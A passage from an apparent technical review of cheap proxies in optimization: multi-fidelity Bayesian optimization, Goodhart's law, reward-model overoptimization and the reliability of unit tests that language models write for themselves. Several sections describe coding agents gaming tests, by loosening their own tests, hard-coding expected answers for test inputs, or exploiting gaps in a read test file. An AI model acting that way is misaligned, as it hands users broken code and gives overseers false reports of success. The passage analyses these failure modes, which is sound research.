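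In practice, the algorithm isn't given a value for ζ. The implementation starts with 1% of the range of the first scores. When the cheap and expensive scores of the same candidate differ by more than ζ, it raises ζ to twice that gap. The proof doesn't cover this way of setting ζ, but the method did well in the experiments and had the lowest regret on all five artificial problems. In a test designed to mislead the algorithm, the cheap function was the expensive one with its sign reversed, so the best candidates looked worst. The algorithm did worse than expensive-only search but eventually recovered, because it kept making expensive evaluations, which exposed the error.

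### Rounds and eliminations

In *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Song, Chen and Yue (2018) divide the search into rounds instead. Each round begins with cheap evaluations and ends with one expensive evaluation, which any standard method of Bayesian optimization can choose. Their algorithm picks the cheap evaluations by how much information each is expected to give about the expensive function per unit of cost. It stops making cheap evaluations when an expensive one would give more information per unit of cost than any of them, when the information gained per unit of cost over the whole round falls too low, or when the budget runs out.

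Their algorithm needs a joint model of all the fidelities rather than a limit on the cheap function's error. The model can learn that a cheap function is consistently 10 points too low but still ranks candidates perfectly. In that case, MF-GP-UCB would need a ζ of at least 10, so it would rule out fewer candidates. But if the joint model is wrong about how the fidelities are related, its estimates of information will be wrong too.

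Successive halving gives every candidate a small amount of resources, discards the worse half, doubles the resources for each remaining candidate, and repeats. With 16 candidates, the rounds use 16 × 1, 8 × 2, 4 × 4 and 2 × 8 units, or 64 in total. Giving all 16 candidates the full 8 units would use 128. The method is simple and needs neither a model nor an estimate of bias. But it never reconsiders a discarded candidate, so it works badly when good candidates start slowly, as the model of molecular properties described earlier did.

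*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which a language model writes new reinforcement-learning algorithms, uses a related scheme. Every new program trains for 50,000 steps with one random seed. The better ones get 200,000 steps with two seeds, and a few get a million steps with three. This last test takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours and uses 60 times as many steps in total as the first. To reach the second level, a program normally has to score well against the current leader on the same short test. While the quota lasts, the best program of each round advances even if it fails this comparison, which gives some protection if the comparison is too strict.

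### When cheap evaluations don't pay

*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) compares multi-fidelity search with search using only the expensive source, on two artificial functions, Branin and Park, and three chemistry problems. It measures the benefit as a "discount", which is positive when the cheap source helps and negative when it hurts. R² measures how informative the cheap source is, with 1 meaning it predicts the expensive scores perfectly and 0 or below meaning it is useless.

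| Problem | Cheap cost as a share of expensive | R² | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good cheap source | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Branin, poor cheap source | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park, good cheap source | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Park, poor cheap source | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
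| Polarizability, degraded cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 or −1, depending on the selection rule |

The poor sources in the table were both more expensive and less informative, but Sabanza-Gil and colleagues also varied cost and informativeness separately on the artificial functions and found that each mattered. The discount could also be negative very early in a search and at its very end. As a rule of thumb, they recommend multi-fidelity search when the cheap source costs less than a tenth as much as the expensive one and has an R² above 0.8. They note that both numbers are hard to know before starting.

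In the budget example, if a cheap evaluation cost 10 instead of 1, half the price of an expensive one, no division of the budget would beat five expensive evaluations unless the correlation was at least about 0.75. Kandasamy and colleagues also found that cheap evaluations gave no advantage over expensive-only search at half the price. The recommended R² of 0.8 is still much stricter than the correlations that were enough in the example. One likely reason is that the example's expensive-only plan picks its five candidates at random, while real expensive-only search uses each result to decide where to look next, which makes it harder to beat.

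Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026), in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, try to remove MF-GP-UCB's need for a known limit on error while keeping its guarantee. They use the Kennedy and O'Hagan model but let ρ vary with the candidate, an extension that *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) had already described. Their algorithm estimates ρ and δ from the results so far and adds the uncertainty about ρ to each candidate's upper limit. It can therefore rely on the cheap source for candidates where that source tracks the expensive one, and discount it elsewhere. They prove a regret bound of the same form as Kandasamy and colleagues', but the bound assumes that ρ changes linearly with the candidate's settings.

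The test on real data used measurements from a superconducting tape. The expensive quantity was the largest current the tape could carry without resistance, at a cost of 10, and the cheap one was the temperature during manufacture, at a cost of 1. Expensive-only search led at first, but the new algorithm overtook it and finished highest. Expensive-only search came second, ahead of the other two methods that used the cheap measurement, MF-GP-UCB and another multi-fidelity algorithm.

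### Staged evaluation in program search

Language models can now supply the candidates for this kind of search. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the next proposals build on the better programs. A user can arrange the evaluation as a cascade, in which a program must do well on easy test cases before it is tested on harder ones. New programs also run on a small scale first, to filter out faulty ones. The search needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, so Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one program.

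Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides evaluation into three gates. The first checks syntax and security without running the program's main logic. A program that fails this gate gets a huge penalty and isn't evaluated further. The second runs functional tests and reports the fraction passed, so the search can distinguish nearly correct programs from badly wrong ones. The third measures performance, such as speed or memory use.

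A gate that rejects programs that don't parse carries little risk, since those programs can't be good. A gate based on a small-scale score can be wrong in both directions. Later stages will catch a bad program it passes, but nothing will recover a good one it rejects. The cascade also doesn't model how its stages are related, so it doesn't learn from these mistakes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known results avoid the problem because the final verdict is quick to obtain. Checking its method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes less than a millisecond. When the verdict is slow or resource-intensive and the search relies on a proxy, a rising score can come from better search or from errors in the proxy, and a leaderboard does not show which (*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, 2026).

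### Janus: searching for the proxy as well

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, show how badly a fixed proxy can fail. They trained a proxy to predict a fluorescent protein's brightness from examples close to the natural version, then searched for brighter variants. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

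Janus is their remedy. It keeps a population of candidate programs and a population of proxy evaluators, which are also programs that a language model writes. A single budget of real evaluations serves both. The system repeats the following steps:

1. The language model produces new candidates by changing programs that have already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several proxies score each candidate, which then waits in a pool.
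3. At regular intervals, a waiting candidate gets a real evaluation. The choice favours candidates with a high predicted score, but also uncertain ones and ones unlike anything in the population.
4. Only a valid real result can bring a program into the population or make it the new leader.
5. The language model writes new proxies, and the system fits them to the real results so far.

Janus scores a proxy mainly on whether its top-ranked programs include the ones that were really best, and gives less weight to its accuracy on the rest. It also keeps a separate record for each proxy in each region of the population, and lowers a proxy's weight there when a program it recommended does worse than expected. Occasionally it sends a candidate to the real evaluator without using the proxies, because a good program that every proxy underrates might otherwise never get a real evaluation. The occasional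 extra questions in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm serve the same purpose.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that had the same budget but no proxies. They counted the real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies achieved by the end:

| Task | Without proxies | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
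| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction was 59%, and Janus finished with the better program in all five tasks. Each task had only three runs, so the individual percentages are rough, but a gain on every task is unlikely to be luck. The "real" evaluations were also simulations, so the experiments don't show how Janus would do with physical batteries or reactors.

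With proxies, Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real evaluation as it did without them. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.7 million tokens to reach the target on the network task, compared with 1.1 million without proxies. On the task with light, it needed about 1 million tokens compared with 0.3 million, and saved eight evaluations. That saving is worth the extra tokens if an evaluation takes ten hours, but not if it takes a minute.

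Improving the proxies during the search seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues switched this off, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network task and 34% on the task with light. Using one proxy at a time reduced it by 15% and 48%. The language model's quality matters too. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on the battery task, Janus still finished ahead, but its average improvement over the whole budget was lower than without proxies, probably because the early proxies were poor.

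They also tried a more conventional proxy, a Gaussian process that treats two programs as similar when a neural network gives their code similar numerical representations. Programs with similar code can behave very differently, and this proxy did worse than using no proxy in four of the five tasks.

### What changes when the agent writes the tests

An agent's own tests easily meet one condition for multi-fidelity search, since they use far fewer resources than a human review. But they don't meet the condition that MF-GP-UCB depends on most, a known limit, ζ, on how far a test score can be from the true value. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes the agent's tests and 0 if it fails, and its true value is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A false pass is then an error of 1, the largest possible, so the only safe value of ζ is 1. Even a program that fails every test then has an upper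 limit of at least 1, so the algorithm can't use the tests to rule out any program, and running them only uses up budget.

That conclusion is too pessimistic about the tests, which can be informative on average even if they are sometimes completely wrong, as in the example from the introduction. The Kennedy and O'Hagan model and Janus can use tests that are informative on average, but they need external verdicts to estimate the size of the bias. Estimating a false-pass rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 programs that external verdicts have shown to be wrong. Agents on SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench get no verdicts while they work, so they have to rely on error rates from earlier tasks, which may not apply to the current one.

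Gaussian processes also assume that similar candidates get similar scores. This is often true of learning rates but often not of code, where changing one character can break a correct program. A test run is therefore less useful for predicting how the next version of a program will score than a training run is for predicting the score of a slightly different learning rate.

The theory also assumes that the cheap function is fixed, but a coding agent can rewrite its tests as it works. If the second version of a program passes a test that the agent has just loosened, its higher score is not evidence that it is better than the first. Lu and colleagues leave evaluators that change over time, including self-improving language models, to future work. Janus handles this problem by rescoring all waiting candidates whenever its proxies change. A coding agent could do the same by keeping earlier versions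 of the program and running the current tests on all of them, which usually takes only computing time.

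## Theory: why a proxy agrees less with its target after selection

In the budget example, the program with the highest internal test score was on average worse than its score suggested. A program comes top partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score favours it. Raising the cutoff score selects for both quality and favourable error.

Suppose a program's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normal with a mean of 0. True values have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.5625, so the correlation between score and true value is 0.80. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the average true value of programs with score m is then

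$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{score} = m] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5625}\, m = 0.64\,m$$

In a batch of 80 programs, the top score averages 3.04, but the program that earned it has an average true value of 1.94. An agent that uses one validation set to pick among many models gets a similarly inflated score for its winner, though there are mathematical limits on the inflation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says this version of the problem seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to mark each score down. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction multiplies each by 0.64, which makes the agent's forecast more realistic but leaves the same program on top. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one program scores 3.0 on the usual test and another scores 2.2 on a test with ten times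 as many examples, which cuts the error variance to a tenth. After the correction, the first program's expected value is 1.92 and the second's is 2.08, so the second is the better choice.

### Correlation among the top scorers

Selection also makes the scores worse at ranking the programs that remain. For normal variables with an overall correlation of ρ, the correlation within a group selected by score is

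$$\rho_{\text{selected}} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 v}}$$

where v is the variance of the scores in the group divided by their variance among all programs. In the top 10% of a normal distribution, v is 0.169, so an overall correlation of 0.80 becomes

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.411}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.169}} = \frac{0.329}{0.684} \approx 0.48$$

The correlation falls because the selected programs all have similar scores, while the part of their true value that the score doesn't predict varies as much as before.

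| Programs kept | Average score | Average true value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 2.19 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 3.33 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.21 | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| Top one in a billion | 7.70 | 4.92 | 0.20 |

The average true value rises all the way down the table even as the correlation falls, so a falling correlation does not mean that further selection does harm. But the true value rises more slowly than the score, so an agent that believes the score will overestimate the true value by a growing amount.

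In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and such failures are now called Goodhart's law. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the case with normally distributed true values and errors "benign", because the correlation goes to zero while the true value keeps growing. They show that it stays benign even if the errors depend on the true values, provided the two are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors. The dependence changes only the rate. If good programs tend to get errors that raise their scores, with a covariance of 0.3, the multiplier for very high scores falls from 0.64 to 0.60, whereas a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.73.

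### When more selection does harm

Whether selection turns harmful depends largely on how common very large errors are. Take true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors that are always positive and average 0.1. With exponential errors, each extra 0.1 makes larger errors about 2.7 times rarer. With power-law errors, doubling the size makes larger errors only 8 times rarer, however large they already are. A distribution in which extreme values are this common has a heavy tail. These are the average true values of the programs that survive selection:

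| Programs kept | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Top one in a million | 0.90 | 0.54 |

For example, a program worth 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a worthless program needs an error of 10. Under the power law, errors above 10 are 73% as common as errors above 9, so the score hardly distinguishes the two programs. Under the exponential, errors above 10 are 22,000 times rarer than errors above 9. That ratio is the same at every high score, so the average stays at 0.90. With normal errors, the ratio keeps growing and the average approaches 1.

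The overall correlation does not predict this failure. It is higher for the proxy with power-law errors (0.98), which eventually fails, than for the proxy with exponential errors (0.94).

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse both kinds of error in general. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, which is about 20% for a correlation of 0.98. That is cautious for this example, where the average true value peaks at about 0.95 when the agent keeps the top 5%. They also consider targets with heavy tails, where a few programs are enormously better than the rest. If the tail of the true values is heavier than the tail of the errors, those programs get most of the top scores, and the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1. Even if the errors have the heavier tail, selection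 can be very strict before it does harm. In one of their illustrations, harm began only when fewer than about one candidate in 4 million was kept, and a coding agent generates far fewer than 4 million candidates for one bug.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) sort such results into regimes. In the benign regime, more optimization keeps helping. In the weak regime, it becomes useless, as with the exponential errors. In the strong regime, the correlation among top scorers turns negative and more optimization lowers the true value, as with the power-law errors. They suggest that the regime depends mainly on how heavy the errors' tail is relative to the target's. They also argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and nobody can tell in advance where more optimization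 will start to do harm.

The location of the breaking point is unknown, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence that the strong regime is the usual one. The proofs cover only a few families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Besides tail weight, the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the true values. If the errors are independent of them, extreme selection in the example can at worst return the average true value to 0.50, the same as picking at random, but if the errors depend on them, the result can be worse than random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors go to the worst candidates, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. In that case, a lighter tail makes the decline faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another in which the true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the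 same variance at every level of quality.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, where each item is a number and the user's taste drifts towards what the system has shown. The proxy assumed that the user held to their original taste ten times as firmly as they really did. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and target correlated at 0.8, the same as in the normal example. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation is a toy, but it shows that a proxy can have an overall correlation of 0.8 with its target and still badly misjudge the version it scores highest.

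For software, the size of a score's errors depends largely on what it measures. The share of tests passed can't exceed 100%, so its errors have no long tail, but a speed-up has no such limit. If real improvements make a program up to three times faster, and one version in a thousand runs a thousand times faster by skipping the computation, a search for the fastest of thousands of versions will select one that skips the computation.

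### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. With software tests, they might look like this:

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains error, and selection favours lucky errors. | An agent times 50 versions of a program once each. The winner was partly lucky and runs slower the next time. |
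| Extremal | The proxy follows the target over the usual range but not at the extremes. | Versions that sort short test lists quickly usually sort long lists quickly too. The very fastest on short lists uses a method that is hopeless for a million entries. |
| Causal | Proxy and target go together without the proxy causing the target. | Careful developers write many tests and few bugs. An agent that adds 100 trivial tests removes no bugs. |
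| Adversarial | An agent with a different aim exploits the proxy. | An agent that earns reward for passing tests recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. |

The remedies differ too. Timing every version ten times reduces regressional error but won't catch a sorting method that breaks down on long lists. Catching that requires testing the extreme candidates on long lists. Janus does something similar when it sends its most promising programs to the real evaluator. If an agent games the tests, adding more of the same kind may just give it more to game, and the usual defence is to keep some tests hidden.

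### Retrying until the tests pass

An agent can apply search pressure without ranking anything, by writing new programs until one passes its tests. Take the test error rates from the introduction, where 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass, and a hard task on which only 10% of the agent's programs are correct. The chance that a passing program is correct is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} = \frac{1}{3}$$

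If each attempt is independent, this holds for the first attempt and the hundredth alike. Retrying only makes it more likely that the agent has something to hand in:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program handed in | Wrong program handed in | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Retries are worthwhile if a wrong program does no harm, since they raise the share of tasks solved from 9% to 33%. But each additional correct program comes with two wrong ones. If a wrong program does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent would do better not to attempt the task.

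Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They tested models on two sets of short Python exercises, with the original tests as the proxy and a much larger set as the target. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution also rounded each number down but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

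Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's level. These models are now far out of date, but this limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose tests let some wrong programs through.

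In practice, programs that pass the tests on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because tasks differ in difficulty and a task on which several attempts have failed is probably a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. All correct programs pass the tests, and so do 25% of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt, 42% on the third, and eventually 37%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two attempts.

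In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models. With smaller penalties, the best number varied a lot between models. The false-pass rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

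Better tests raise the ceiling. If only 2% of wrong programs passed in the hard task above, a passing program would be correct 83% of the time. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has no ceiling. The calculation also assumes that the agent starts from scratch on each attempt. An agent that reads the error message and revises its program may do better if it fixes the fault, or worse if it only fits the program to the tests.

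### Overoptimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing as optimization increases come from chatbots. Developers train a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot's answers to score highly on it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how far this can go before the answers get worse. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and used the gold model to measure the effect on the target.

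They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, step by step, so that it produces higher-scoring answers. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

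$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were five times β, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

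Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment that went up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

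Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because under them the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. Optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and what the proxy learned no longer holds for them. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may reward answers that are far too long. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels as the answers change may therefore help. By their formula, retraining k times would add βd ln k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning, if the constants stayed the same each time. They did not test this prediction.

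*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. The target was how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, so a language model again stood in for people. Neither experiment measures the gap between the stand-in and what people want. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies were also built alike, so they may share errors that a human judge would not make.

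Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined a common precaution, a penalty on the KL divergence that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. They proved that if the reward model's errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than at the start. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which counts against treating the strong regime as the default. But if the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment also had light tails, the gold score declined anyway. The likely reason is that the proof assumes errors are independent of the true value, while a trained proxy makes its worst errors on particular kinds of answer. In that experiment, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early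 would have.

### What an optimizer adds to selection

An agent that selects from a fixed batch can only pick up errors already in the batch. If one program in a million exploits a flaw in the tests, about one in 20,000 batches of 50 will contain such a program. An agent that revises its best program and tests it again can find the exploit much sooner, because each partial exploit raises the score and becomes the starting point for the next.

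Suppose there are 20 tests, and one revision in 20 adds a line that checks for the input of a failing test and returns the expected answer. The chance that 20 such lines appear together in a single attempt is about 1 in 10²⁶. But an agent that keeps every revision that passes one more test will collect all 20 in about 400 revisions. The final program passes every test but may not solve any of the actual problem. This can happen without the agent intending it, because keeping revisions that raise the score is enough to produce it.

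*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in training. Optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, where superficial features dominate the proxy's score. The search for brighter proteins described earlier failed this way.

But step-by-step optimization is not always worse than selection. When Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. They considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. A current coding agent can read a test file, work out what it fails to check, and write a program that exploits the omission, so it may need only one revision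 where blind search needs 400.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent able to find the best possible strategy for a fixed proxy does worse on the target than one that acts without knowing anything about the target or its environment. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acts at random, hardly anything happens, because even getting a change accepted takes competence. An agent of limited ability can produce valuable results when its proxy is a score based on outages and simulation tests, but a highly capable agent that maximizes the same score could find ways to raise it that ruin the grid.

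The theorem concerns extremely capable agents and an objective that never changes, so it gives no estimate of how often current coding agents go wrong. The assumption of a fixed objective fails when a team keeps checking some of the agent's work and corrects tests that turn out to be wrong, because the agent's proxy then changes.

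## Experiments on the accuracy of self-written tests

The calculations so far used assumed error rates for an agent's tests. Researchers measure these rates by having a language model write tests for a programming task, then running the tests on programs they already know to be correct or incorrect.

### Two ways a test goes wrong

A unit test pairs an input with an expected output, and either can be at fault. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty function that should return the next palindrome after a given number but goes wrong on numbers that aren't multiples of 10. A test with input 120 and expected output 121 is correct, but it misses the bug because the function also returns 121. An input of 123 exposes the bug because the function doesn't return the right answer, 131.

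A model testing new code has no correct program to run, so it has to work out the expected output by reasoning. If it gets that output wrong, the test rejects a correct program. The grading instructions in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test suites written from specifications, list some typical mistakes. A test may be based on a misread sentence, require an exact value that the specification leaves open, or depend on timing.

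A test gives a false pass when its input doesn't expose the program's bug. A wrong expected output usually causes a false fail, but it causes a false pass if the program produces the same wrong output.

### Repairing code with self-written tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, asked four models to write a program and ten tests for each of several hundred Python problems. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all now far out of date. The problems came from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short exercises, and LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems.

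On HumanEval, 98% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 90% of its expected outputs were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites had every output right. If the errors had been spread at random, about 34% of suites would have had every output right, so the errors must cluster on particular exercises, presumably the ones GPT-4o found hard. Asking for 20 tests instead of ten lowered the share of fully correct suites to 48%.

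Each model then ran its program on its own tests and revised the program if any test failed. There are four possible cases:

| | All tests pass | Some test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | The model rightly keeps it | False fail: the model revises a correct program |
| Program wrong | False pass: the bug stays | True detection: the model can fix the bug |

On HumanEval and MBPP, correct programs failed the model's own tests more often than wrong programs did. According to the published rates for HumanEval, GPT-4o's first program was wrong on 12% of the exercises, under a stricter version of the benchmark's tests, and the test suite it wrote contained an error on 41%. A correct program fails any test with a wrong expected output. So even if every wrong program had coincided with a faulty suite, correct programs would have failed on about 29% of the exercises, while wrong programs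 could have failed on at most 12%. Most of the programs that GPT-4o set out to repair were therefore already correct.

Chen, Tao and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. The model learned only that its program had failed, or it also saw the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, or it saw an execution trace. A trace lists the values of the program's variables before and after each block of code. With a trace, the model saw neither the expected output nor whether the test had passed, and had to judge for itself whether the program was right. These are the percentages of problems solved after two rounds of repair, using the stricter tests for HumanEval and MBPP:

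| Feedback | GPT-4o: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 87.8 | 76.5 | 46.0 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 55.8 |
| Bare failure | 86.6 | 77.5 | 49.1 | 86.6 | 76.2 | 55.8 |
| Failure with details | 85.4 | 76.5 | 48.0 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 49.3 |
| Execution trace | 88.4 | 79.1 | 47.6 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 56.4 |
| Details from the benchmark's own tests | 92.1 | 83.1 | – | 94.5 | 86.0 | – |

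The last row shows that both models could repair programs when the tests were right. With details from its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly ten percentage points lower on HumanEval, a loss of 16 of 164 exercises. Details probably do more harm than a report that only says the test failed, because they give the model a specific wrong answer to match. In one case, GPT-4o had correctly written a function that finds the last place where a list decreases. Its test gave 1 as the answer for a list where the right answer was 4, and GPT-4o changed the function to match the test.

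A trace avoids this because it uses only the test's input, which is nearly always valid. The measured gains are small, though. One or two points on HumanEval is two or three exercises, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended slightly below its first attempt on both sets of short exercises. Traces have a much clearer advantage over detailed feedback than over no repair.

GPT-4o did benefit from its own tests on LiveCodeBench. More than half of its first programs there were wrong, so a failing test was more likely to indicate a real bug, which is the base-rate effect described in the introduction. Self-written tests are therefore most useful for repair on tasks that the model often gets wrong, provided it can still work out the expected outputs.

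### UTGen and UTDebug

Prasad and colleagues measured the two faults separately. They asked models to write tests that would expose the bugs in 170 subtly wrong programs, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of a reference test suite. Some models saw only the task description, and others also saw the faulty program. Their method for training a model to write such tests, UTGen, has a language model insert bugs into correct programs and keeps the inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected output, and the model being trained learns to produce both the input and that output.

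| Model | What it worked from | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| | Description and faulty program | 40% | 41% | 15% |
| | The same, after UTGen training | 42% | 58% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description | 25% | 47% | 11% |
| | Description and faulty program | 52% | 48% | 29% |
| | The same, after UTGen training | 56% | 59% | 35% |
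| GPT-4o | Description | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| | Description and faulty program | 55% | 60% | 33% |

The 7B model showed a trade-off. Seeing the faulty program helped it find inputs that broke the program, but these tended to be awkward cases whose correct output it couldn't predict. The 32B model and GPT-4o found far more program-breaking inputs without any loss of output accuracy, although Prasad and colleagues present the trade-off as a general problem. Even the best model produced a usable test only about a third of the time.

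The repair procedure UTDebug limits the damage from bad tests in two ways. First, the model works out the expected output for each test input eight times and uses the most common answer, discarding the test if no answer gets enough votes. Second, the model revises the program using one failing test, but keeps the revision only if the program then passes more of the generated tests overall.

With UTGen's tests and both safeguards, voting and backtracking, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% of 325 faulty programs. It repaired 34.4% without backtracking, 26.2% without voting, and 23.1% with no tests at all. The safeguards don't make up for poor tests, however. On the 170 harder programs, the 32B model repaired 33% without tests but only 23% with tests written from the description alone. Most of those tests had inputs that didn't expose the bug, and a faulty program that passes its tests gets no further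 repair.

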